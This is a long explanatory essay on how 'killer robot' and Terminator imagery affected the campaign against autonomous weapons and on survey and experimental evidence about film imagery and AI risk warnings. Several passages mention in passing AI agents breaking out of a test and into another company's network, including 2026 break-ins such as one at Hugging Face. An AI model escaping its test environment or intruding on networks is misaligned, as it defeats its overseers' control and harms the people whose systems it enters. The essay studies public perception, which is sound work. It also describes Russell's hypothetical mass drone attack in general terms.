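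## What happened when campaigners against autonomous weapons used the killer-robot image?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons had trouble with science fiction years before warnings of extinction from AI became front-page news. They chose the name "killer robots" themselves, but journalists connected it with the Terminator, and some officials treated the whole subject as fiction. In 2017 one of the best-known scientists on their side helped make a film meant to give people a different picture.

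An autonomous weapon doesn't need legs or a face. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares it to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but the program chooses the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before. Russell wrote that there was "no mystery, no evil intent, no self-awareness" in this in the spring 2022 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*.

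### The name and the headlines

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published the report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The following February it emailed Russell, asking him to support a new campaign. The email puzzled him because the organisation had spent more than four decades investigating atrocities committed by humans. Human Rights Watch warned that robots might accidentally target children playing with toy guns, and that they would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing civilians.

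The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched in London in April 2013. By 2014 governments were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. The campaign's name didn't keep the subject off the agenda and may have helped to get it there, since "killer robots" is easier to understand and remember than "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but the campaign also had serious legal arguments and experienced organisers.

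Journalists immediately referred to the films. In May 2013 The Economist published "Terminator or Robocop?" A year later the Wall Street Journal published "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", using the films' name for Skynet's nuclear attack. Russell says the press also kept illustrating the subject with Terminators.

The campaigners avoided film references in their official documents but were less strict elsewhere. In February 2014 Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on its website, about a new film in which Americans argue over whether to let armed robots police their streets. In May, as the first Geneva talks approached, she wrote another post, "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", for Human Rights Watch. A government lawyer reading a policy paper may distrust an argument that starts with a film,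 but a blog post has to attract people who have never thought about the law of war.

### How films might help and hinder

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who also ran opinion surveys on autonomous weapons, interviewed leading advocates in depth and took part in key campaign events as an observer. Scholars of international relations had often asserted that popular culture affects policy but had rarely tested this by observing people who make policy.

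She built on constitutive theories of fiction, which concern how shared stories shape what people take a "robot" to be and which questions about it seem sensible or silly. A causal theory concerns a later effect, and would predict that diplomats who had seen *The Terminator* would vote differently from those who hadn't.

If a constitutive theory is right, familiar films might make it easier for different policy communities to talk to each other. The debate over autonomous weapons involves engineers, military officers, human-rights investigators and diplomats, who share little vocabulary. Even the word "autonomy" caused so much confusion that explaining it was one of Russell's three jobs when he addressed the Geneva meeting in 2015. But most of these people know the same films. A lawyer who doesn't know how a targeting program works can ask an engineer how close it is to the Terminator, and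 the engineer can start by explaining the differences.

The same films might make it harder to establish the norm the campaigners wanted, a shared understanding that no machine should decide to kill a person. Governments have little reason to agree on a rule for a weapon they think is imaginary, and a government that wants the weapon can call it imaginary to end the discussion. The films can also direct the norm at the wrong technology, so that a general could sincerely promise never to build Skynet while ordering thousands of drones that choose their own targets.

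The same remark can convey a warning or trivialize it, depending on the setting. A joke about the Terminator may start a useful conversation between an engineer and an ambassador over coffee, but if the ambassador repeats it in a formal session, it gives delegates a reason to move on to the next item.

Interviews and observation are good ways to learn how people use these references, but they can't show how the campaign would have fared under a duller name. Advocates also have a motive to tell a researcher that their concerns come from the law rather than the cinema. Carpenter reduced this problem by also watching them at events. Her evidence mostly concerns words and stories among people who already worked on the issue, so an editor can't use it to judge how a still from a film affects newspaper readers.

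### An official who ruled out Skynet

Russell wrote that "Terminator-style robots" in the media misled the public into thinking that autonomous weapons were science fiction and that the problem was Skynet becoming conscious, hating humans and trying to kill everyone.

The misunderstanding reached senior levels of government. Russell told Crowder (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about meeting a very senior official at the American Defense Department. The official said "with a straight face" that he had consulted his experts and that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, although nobody in the campaign had claimed there was. Russell concluded that if this official had no idea what the campaigners meant, probably nobody else knew either.

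The story shows that the confusion was real, but not that newspaper pictures of the Terminator caused it. The official might have misunderstood because of the films, the campaign's name, or the separate debate about superintelligent machines, in which Russell was a prominent voice.

Russell also thought the campaign had made a mistake by concentrating on accidents, such as the child with the toy gun, because this invited the American and British reply that better targeting would protect civilians. He worried about scale. An army with 100 pilots can fly about 100 remotely piloted drones at once, but autonomous weapons don't need a person to supervise each one, so a small group can launch as many as it can buy.

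Russell imagined a four-rotor drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. A shipping container could hold a million of them. Somebody could program them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, while leaving the buildings standing. He therefore regards small autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction.

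A Terminator conveys almost none of this. It is large, strong and expensive-looking, and one seems to replace one soldier. Russell did include "skeletal humanoid robots" in his list of machines that could carry a weapon, but only with the words "if you must". The picture misrepresents what the weapon would look like and leaves out why he thinks it is dangerous, which is that there could be a million of them.

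### *Slaughterbots*

Russell first tried the usual methods. He gave dozens of presentations, led a delegation of scientists to the White House and helped launch an open letter in July 2015 that 4,667 AI researchers signed. Then he wrote a one-page outline for a short film. A production company turned it into a script that kept little of his original, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that wrote the list of AI myths, paid for it. The institute's *Slaughterbots* (2017) is dated 13 November and premiered that month at the Geneva talks.

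The film lasts just under eight minutes. On stage, the head of an invented arms company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience his latest product, a drone that fits in his hand. It recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and carries a small explosive charge, which it uses to blow open a mannequin's skull. He then presents swarms of the drones as a way to kill chosen groups of people. In the film's other storyline, unknown attackers use them to murder members of the US Congress and students at universities in several countries. Russell appears at the end to say that people can still prevent this future.

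The filmmakers generated every drone by computer, including the one in the executive's hand, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the presentation was real. The experts' mistake suggests that the drone looked like something an engineer could soon build. Russell told Crowder that the necessary techniques already existed, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the weapon in less than two years.

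By 22 December the film had over two million views and had prompted dozens of news stories, according to CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article by one of the film's critics. CNN called it "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". Russell was also pleased that stills from it gradually began to replace Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons. He gave no count and had an obvious interest in the film's success. But even an American defence information site, when it reposted a critical article about the film in May 2018, used a picture whose file name describes an aircraft from *Slaughterbots* releasing lethal micro-drones.

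Picture editors had replaced one fictional image with another. The new one showed large numbers of small flying machines, which is much closer to Russell's argument. It also came from a film whose makers wanted a ban, so a newspaper that used it to illustrate a neutral report was showing one side's idea of the future.

The film did not stop officials from calling the subject fiction. After Russell's presentation at the November 2017 meeting, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu, an armed drone whose current version is about the size of a dinner plate. Russell cites a 2021 United Nations report as evidence that Kargus autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

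The ambassador may have got his number from the campaigners themselves rather than from decades of Terminator pictures. Russell recalls that in 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners were still insisting that autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". He could not understand why, since his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". The campaigners' forecast had made the weapons sound distant, and the ambassador's was almost the same. Russia was also among the governments that least wanted a treaty, so the ambassador had a reason to say "science fiction" whether or not he believed it.

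### Was the film science fiction too?

The best-known criticism of the film came from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had led the Defense Department working group that drafted the American policy on autonomy in weapons. In the 2017 article he wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda but fails miserably as an argument for a ban. He thought its slick production hid leaps of logic, and he called it "very much science fiction".

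Scharre accepted that the technology was feasible but disputed the film's assumptions about what people would do with it. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four he attacked: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He called these questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful".

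Russell had already answered some of this in his interview with Crowder. He knew of no effective defence. The US Navy had a laser that could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time, but he doubted it would work against a big swarm. Defensive swarms would have to be waiting almost everywhere somebody might attack.

Russell and Scharre disagreed less about terrorists than their argument suggests. Russell thought that a group with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, because autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands. Terrorists would need someone else to make that many. He compared a ban to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which stops companies from mass-producing poisons even though it can't stop everyone from mixing one. Scharre doubted that governments would ever build such a stockpile or let terrorists get hold of it, whereas Russell wanted a treaty to make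 sure they didn't.

The film's makers published a reply, which Scharre called thorough and point by point. In a second article, in February 2018, he declined to continue the argument and instead tried to explain the disagreement. According to CNAS's summary (2018), he argued that people can agree on what engineers are able to build and still disagree strongly about what will happen, because the outcome also depends on politics and on how institutions react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed out that armed groups had recently launched several drone attacks, including one by 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger attacks with more autonomy, and eventually swarms, but still thought such groups were unlikely to reach the scale of mass destruction.

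Later developments haven't settled this. Choussat (2026), in the newsletter AI Frontiers, argues that it is easier to design drones for indiscriminate slaughter than for the battlefield, where a weapon has to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy and cope with decoys. The argument supports the film's technical premise, but it doesn't show that a government would build such drones in large numbers and lose control of them, which Scharre doubted.

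Other critics were more worried about the film's effect on its audience. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins*, a debate published when the film came out, Lee warned that an "overactive imagination risks panic and distress". In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Keith Scott of De Montfort University criticised the film along with Russell's 2021 Reith Lecture, one of an annual series of BBC talks. He said the film takes a deliberately extreme position and owes more to the dystopian television series *Black Mirror* than to reasoned analysis.

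Scott thinks this hides duller and probably more important uses of AI. Combat troops made up only 11% of the American army in Iraq in 2005, and most of the rest supported them, so he expects AI to matter first in supply, maintenance and data analysis. He also says he has seen no desire for autonomous weapons among the British military people he talks to, though he admits this evidence is anecdotal. But autonomous weapons may need a treaty even if they are rare, and Scott himself accepts that other countries and terrorists may have fewer scruples than Western forces.

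Using a more accurate picture did not spare the campaigners the charge of science fiction. *Slaughterbots* corrected the shape and size of the machine, and Scharre agreed that someone could build it. But he still called the film science fiction because of the story it told about governments and terrorists. He was objecting to the forecast, so no other picture could have answered him.

### Where are the people?

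Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark object to humanoid pictures for another reason. Their project, AutoNorms, examines how weapons that use AI change ideas of acceptable conduct in war. In *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, AutoNorms researcher Nadibaidze (2024) says the usual pictures show white or metallic humanoids holding guns, pressing nuclear buttons or marching in ranks with angry faces. Many come from stock libraries and have the Terminator's red eyes. Some outlets print such a picture and explain in the caption that killer robots don't look like this.

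Nadibaidze agrees with Russell that such pictures wrongly place the weapons in the future. She adds that they suggest conscious machines will replace soldiers and fight robot wars, whereas armed forces mostly plan to use AI alongside people. An officer might, for example, approve a target that software has recommended. The difficult questions are then how much the officer understood and who is responsible for a mistake, which a picture without the officer can't illustrate.

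Nadibaidze's most original point is that pictures of a robot turning on its creators may lead readers to overlook the people who are to blame. Such pictures make the danger look like something that simply happens to humanity. In reality a ministry decides to buy a weapon, a company decides to build it and a commander decides to use it, and each could have chosen differently. She would like the pictures to show more of the people who make these decisions, and more of the soldiers and civilians whom the systems might harm.

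By this standard *Slaughterbots* is better than its stills. Much of the film shows an executive proudly selling the weapon, so viewers see somebody making a choice. He doesn't appear in a still of drones pouring out of an aircraft.

Both campaigners and officials have helped keep robot images in use. Stop Killer Robots has a robot mascot called David Wreckham, who tells the public that not all robots will be as friendly as he is. When diplomats and experts met in Vienna in April 2024 to discuss regulating autonomous weapons, a cut-out of a metallic robot stood at the entrance. Nadibaidze accepts that campaigners use popular culture to get people interested, but she sees the robot in Vienna as a sign that even specialists haven't thought enough about pictures.

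Defence officials also refer to the films when they speak. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* calls their references to popular culture "rhetorical repertoires", ready-made comparisons they use to explain what is at stake. It argues that talk of Terminators may hide ordinary uses of AI, such as processing data and supporting decisions. Scott makes the same complaint. Stanford University's page about the article nevertheless has a picture of the Terminator at the top.

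Nadibaidze bases her argument on what the pictures contain. She says they could shape misperceptions, but she doesn't claim to have measured any. A diplomat who walked past the cut-out in Vienna may still have discussed human control sensibly inside.

### The same pictures in 2026

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the Geneva talks ended on 21 November with only a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

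This shouldn't be counted as a failure of the killer-robot image. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Activists accuse Russia and the United States of doing so. Russell similarly suspected that the Americans and British disliked his 2015 presentation because they wanted to stay militarily ahead. A government with that motive would probably oppose a ban however well it understood the weapons.

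Coverage of the November talks still included both kinds of picture. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), an article on the website JusticeInfo, appeared under a stock image whose file name is "killer robots army". Newsday ran the Associated Press report with a photograph of a Ukrainian FP-1 attack drone at its launch, although the headline above it still used the phrase "killer robots". Readers can see from the photograph what sort of machine the phrase refers to, but not from the caption whether this drone chooses its own targets, and many military drones don't. Nadibaidze makes the same complaint about the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that often illustrates articles on autonomous weapons although it isn't one.

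Stop Killer Robots has kept its name for more than 13 years. The website that carries its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* uses "killer robots" in headings on race, gender and young people, and describes the group's aim as new international law to ensure human control over force. The Future of Life Institute has also kept the term it coined, releasing a follow-up video, *Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them*, in March 2025. Both groups evidently think the benefits of a frightening name outweigh the misunderstandings it causes.

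### How far the case applies to extinction warnings

Autonomous weapons are physical objects, so an editor who wants to avoid the Terminator can print a photograph of a drone, and a campaigner can put a real one on a table in front of a diplomat. Even the drone invented for *Slaughterbots* only combined smaller versions of parts that already existed. A software agent offers nothing comparable to photograph.

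The weapons also exist already, at least in an early form. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few places, though not yet widely. Evidence can therefore refute the claim that they are science fiction. Warnings of extinction concern what future software might do, so even the break-ins of 2026 can't refute somebody who doubts that AI agents could ever kill everyone.

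Skynet is also a distraction in the debate over autonomous weapons, but it is close to the subject of the debate over extinction. Campaigners against autonomous weapons fear what people will do with machines that follow orders. In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Scharre said that "at some level a human is always involved", and that robots building and launching other robots was not a near-term prospect. For these campaigners, the problem with a Terminator still is that it suggests a machine rebellion. People who warn of extinction often do fear that machines will escape human control, so their problem with the still is the android's body and gun. Russell has worked on both problems and would need a different replacement picture for each.

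## What do surveys and experiments show?

Opponents of the campaign against autonomous weapons accused it of frightening people with the name "killer robots". In 2013 Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" to simplify a complicated subject. Charli Carpenter, who later published interviews with the campaigners, saw that she could test this, because if the name is a scare tactic, people should be more afraid of the weapons when they hear it than when they hear a neutral name.

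### Two names for the same weapon

Carpenter put two questions into a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. The first asked how people felt about letting machines choose targets. Half the respondents read a version in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". The second asked about the campaign for a ban. Half the respondents saw its real name, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the other half saw "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons".

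The wording made almost no difference, and the small difference fell within the survey's margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons, and nearly 40% of the whole sample opposed them strongly. Most also supported the idea of a campaign to ban them, under either name.

A reader of the blog objected that fear was the wrong thing to worry about. He thought "killer robots" would remind people of the Terminator and make it easy for opponents to belittle a serious issue. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both "competing hypotheses", and that the name had little effect either way, "at least on this test".

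The survey could have missed an effect smaller than about six percentage points, because chance alone can easily produce a gap of that size with 500 people in each half. It could also have missed two effects that cancel out. If the name frightened 5% of people into opposing the weapons and made another 5% stop taking them seriously, the totals would stay the same. Everyone in the survey had agreed to answer questions, whereas the trivialization argument is mostly about people who hear the word "robots" and stop listening. Carpenter's conversations with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the name mainly to get media attention, which this kind of survey doesn't measure.

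### Reminding people of the films

In a 2018 paper, Carpenter and Kevin Young tested the effect of the films as well as the name. According to their summary on the political science site Good Authority, they gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about autonomous weapons, so they had the films in mind when they gave their opinions. The other half got it afterwards.

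Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more so if the list came first. Young and Carpenter found this effect of the list only among the most devoted fans.

The result for the name shouldn't count as a second confirmation of the 2013 survey. Both samples had 1,000 Americans, and Young and Carpenter mention "an earlier exploratory analysis" but don't make clear whether they surveyed new people or analysed the old answers more thoroughly.

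Fans may oppose the weapons because of what they have watched, but people who already distrust machines may also enjoy films in which machines go wrong. The stronger reaction among fans who saw the list first is better evidence that films affect opinion, because the order of the questions was random. It still comes from a small part of the sample, where a chance result is more likely. If the effect is real, it counts against the trivialization argument, at least for these fans, because thinking about killer-robot films made them more opposed to the weapons, when ridicule should have made them less so.

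Young and Carpenter concluded that films affect people's opinions of autonomous weapons only after deep immersion in science fiction, and that "superficial exposure to killer robot memes" isn't enough. A thumbnail of the Terminator is very superficial exposure, so the finding gives little support to those who defend film pictures as a way to convey warnings.

Young and Carpenter also noticed that few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. But people don't always know where their ideas come from. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) describes interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. Eight said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven of them had brought up science fiction themselves during the interview.

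### What people take from a film

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted. About a third used a film as shorthand and expected the interviewer to understand. Asked to imagine a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." This fits Matthew Yglesias's claim that the films give strangers something in common to talk about. But the students mostly described uprisings, machine dictatorships and wars between people and robots, so the shorthand conveyed the misleading parts of the films as well as the useful ones.

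Only six students thought science fiction was entirely unrealistic, and two thought it was highly realistic. Most of the others thought the films exaggerated something true. They tended to put the worst futures 100 or 200 years away. This view is milder than the ridicule Kelsey Piper described, but it could do similar harm by making it seem unnecessary to act now. Teemu Roos had the same worry about lawmakers.

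Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble a film plot. They inferred this from how students talked about the films and didn't test whether anyone would reject a real warning. A few students found the films so one-sided that they became more positive about AI.

Half the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out and half in 2024 and 2025. Students interviewed later relied less on films and more on their own experience with chatbots, though some thought the speed of progress had made the films more believable. The sample was small, young and from one city, so the numbers can't be applied to the general public.

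Interviews also can't separate the effect of a film from that of everything else a person has seen. To do that, researchers have to choose which film each person watches. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with 56 students. They showed 29 of them *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his household robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length in which journalists interview a man who says he is building a time machine. The students then rated how clear an idea they had of humanlike robots that care for the elderly, and how willing they would be to use one.

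On a five-point scale, people who had seen the robot film rated their idea of such robots a full point clearer than those who had not. About 16 days later, the gap was still 0.97 points. But viewers were not noticeably more willing to use a robot. The difference of 0.16 points was well within what chance would produce in so small a group.

Appel and colleagues found an indirect connection. Students with a clearer idea of the robots also felt that using one suited their principles, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random, so students who already liked the idea of a robot carer may have found it easier to form a clear picture of one.

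This experiment gives some support to the argument that a film can convey an idea, since the film's effect on the students lasted at least two weeks. But the students rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether it was correct. They also came away with a clearer idea of what the film had shown them, a humanoid robot. If *The Terminator* works the same way, it will give people a much clearer idea of the android than of Skynet. The robot in *Robot & Frank* is friendly, and the researchers acknowledged that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

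They also cite an experiment by David Rapp and others that comes closer to the trivialization argument. Readers used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from a more ordinary story. So people seem to partly discount what they learn in an obviously unreal setting. But the information in that experiment was part of the story, and nobody knows whether readers apply the same discount to a true article because the picture above it comes from a film.

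### Warnings in words alone

If people rejected warnings of AI extinction out of hand because they sounded like science fiction, reading them would not change their opinions. The largest test of this is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's were about AI catastrophes, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

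The catastrophe headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question in the third experiment gave a weaker result, which could have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made. The question's wording, whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, also combined two different beliefs, since somebody might think AI could kill everyone without thinking that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

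The experiments were mainly meant to test the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. But they also rated those harms as somewhat more likely, and in the third experiment neither rating clearly changed. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing people's alertness to present problems. The data don't support a much stronger claim. People in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

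A written warning can make people take the risk of AI catastrophe more seriously, but the effect is modest. No group saw a film still, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect.

A master's student at Oxford tested how the tone of a warning affected 1,200 Americans. One group read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, another read a more hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a third read a mixture of the two, and a control group read none of them. The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Only 2% of the control group called the risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the frightening article. But its readers found it less credible than the other readers found theirs, which weakened its effect.

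This is probably the best experimental evidence that both sides of the argument about film pictures could be right. The same article alarmed people and made them more suspicious, but the alarm outweighed the suspicion. A picture of the Terminator might have the same effect, or the suspicion might outweigh the alarm, since an image from a film gives readers an obvious reason to doubt the article.

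All three articles increased support for regulating AI, with no clear difference between them. The frightening one raised support for a six-month pause in development the most. The student wrote only one article for each tone, so something other than fear or hope may explain the differences. The student also admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

Writers can also make AI sound like a film character without mentioning a film, by saying that it thinks or makes decisions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people in the United States for their views before and after they read a packet of articles seven or eight pages long. Two packets were about the language models behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, such as Netflix's. The packets on each topic differed in wording. Where one had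 the phrase that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other had that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained extracts from published articles on catastrophic risk and other severe harms.

The analysis covered 815 people, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday packet. Humanlike wording had little or no effect on their opinions, including on whether people might lose control of AI. The Doomsday packet had a substantial effect, and its readers also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. The articles' claims about AI therefore mattered much more than their humanlike wording. A humanlike face in a picture may likewise matter little, but Hou and colleagues tested only words.

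They also excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of the nine comprehension questions correctly. This was sensible, because people who haven't read an article can't be persuaded by it, but it removed the people the trivialization argument is about, who see something that looks like science fiction and don't bother to read on.

Another experiment, with 170 Americans, concerned social networks where AI agents talk to one another without people taking part directly. Such networks sound like science fiction, but a real one, Moltbook, had recently appeared. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports that participants who read a short article about these networks were more likely to see AI as a threat to human existence than those who read about uses of AI that serve people. Most of this effect came from people who used AI tools heavily.

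This is some evidence against the view that people dismiss a danger because it resembles science fiction. Machines conspiring among themselves is an old plot, and the people it worried were those most familiar with AI. But the difference may be partly due to the comparison group reading about helpful AI, which could have reassured them. With 170 people, the finding about heavy users also needs repeating before anyone relies on it. It concerns heavy users of chatbots, whereas skluug's critics expected the comparison with films to put off engineers and officials.

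### Do extinction warnings make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people believe warnings of extinction but do nothing about them. They accept that the danger is real, but think campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead. Their survey supports only part of the psychological explanation and campaign strategy they propose.

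An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Researchers use this method because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly, which makes it hard to tell which messages are more compelling.

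Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, this was true "across all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice like this shows which messages people prefer, not how well any of them works. A message can rank last and still persuade people. The survey had no group that saw no message, so it can't show that a warning of extinction fails to move people. Respondents said what would make them act, but the survey didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician. It also tested only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what could be said, and a single message can change a theme's result. One badly received message about a chatbot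 therapist lowered the result for the mental health theme.

The result is therefore compatible with what Hoes and Gilardi found, because a headline about extinction can make someone a little more worried and still have less effect than a message about that person's job.

To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They take these ideas from research on other subjects, and their survey didn't test them. They also think *Terminator* and *The Matrix* help audiences understand catastrophic risk but can leave the impression that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains". None of the survey's 18 messages tested this claim.

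The recommendation also depends on a further expectation, that a public worried about jobs and children will demand rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. That might happen, but a law that protects children from manipulative chatbots needn't address an AI agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's network. The survey can help a campaigner choose a leaflet, but it can't show that the leaflet would lead to a law that reduces catastrophic risk.

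People who choose to hear a longer explanation can react differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Beforehand, the audience members who took part gave a median estimate of 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe if people developed advanced AI unimpeded. Afterwards the median was 70%, and 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most.

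These people weren't typical, since they had gone to an event about AI risk and half of them already thought the chance was 50% or more. There was also no comparison group. But the event shows that some people respond strongly to a warning about extinction when somebody has time to explain it, as Yglesias's imaginary researcher does. Trippenbach and colleagues tested short messages on people who hadn't asked for them, which is closer to how most people see a newspaper headline. Their survey took place almost a year before the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and public opinion may have changed since.

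### The experiment with film pictures

One experiment put pictures of the Terminator next to a warning. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", which is close to what Stephen Hawking had told the BBC. Others read that it could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the rest read both claims or neither.

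The researchers varied the pictures separately from the texts. One group saw the Amazon Echo Dot and the logo of Apple's Siri, and another saw two friendly-looking real robots. A third saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous robot from an *Avengers* film. The fourth saw no pictures. Combining these four conditions with four texts made 16 combinations. Afterwards people said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly in favour).

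Bingaman and colleagues found that the film pictures made no significant difference to support for AI on average, though they had expected the pictures to lower it. Their effect depended on the accompanying text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read about progress and saw Siri and the Echo Dot, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read about the end of humanity and saw the Terminator, Skynet and Ultron.

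People who saw both the film pictures and the warning liked AI less than other people who read the warning. Their score was 0.19 points below the average of 2.41 for everyone who read it. If the pictures had made the warning look silly, these people should have liked AI more. On this evidence, a picture of the Terminator is more likely to strengthen a warning than to trivialize it.

The evidence is weak, however. The combined effect of text and pictures was small, and Bingaman and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the warning with film pictures and the same warning without a picture. Only about 140 people would have seen the version with film pictures, so their average is uncertain by about 0.15 points either way. The lowest of 16 averages is also likely to be low partly by chance.

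The score doesn't measure belief in the warning either. Somebody might dislike AI more after seeing a frightening robot and still think the warning of human extinction is nonsense. Respondents read only a single sentence beginning "Some say", with no headline, named expert or argument. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when many people had much less experience of AI to compare with the films.

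Pictures have had clearer effects in studies of other subjects. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues showed people pictures and texts from news about war and conflict. Pictures alone influenced opinions and intended behaviour more than texts alone did. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the pictures in their study may have been unfamiliar or too ambiguous to guide people's views of AI. War photographs also differ from pictures of the Terminator in that they show real events.

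### The missing test

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only the picture on a story about AI catastrophe and measured belief or concern. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could take a real article, such as a report on the 2023 extinction statement, and randomly assign readers to see it with no picture, a still of the Terminator, a stock image of a robot or a photograph of one of the scientists who signed the statement. The headline and text would be the same for everyone.

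A fifth group could see a picture that looks like evidence, such as a screenshot from a real break-in by an AI agent. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, realistic pictures that seemed to provide strong evidence were associated with greater belief in false headlines. Such pictures might also increase belief in a true warning. If so, a still from a film may weaken a warning less by making readers laugh than by taking the place of a picture that would have convinced them.

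Afterwards, the researchers should ask readers how likely they think the catastrophe is, how credible they found the article and how much they worry about the danger. They should also ask readers to describe in their own words how the catastrophe might come about. Without that last question, the researchers couldn't tell someone who had understood the warning from someone who was now terrified of androids. Asking again two weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did, would show what people remember. The researchers should find out who has seen the films in a separate survey some time earlier, because asking just beforehand would remind everyone of the Terminator.

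The test would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

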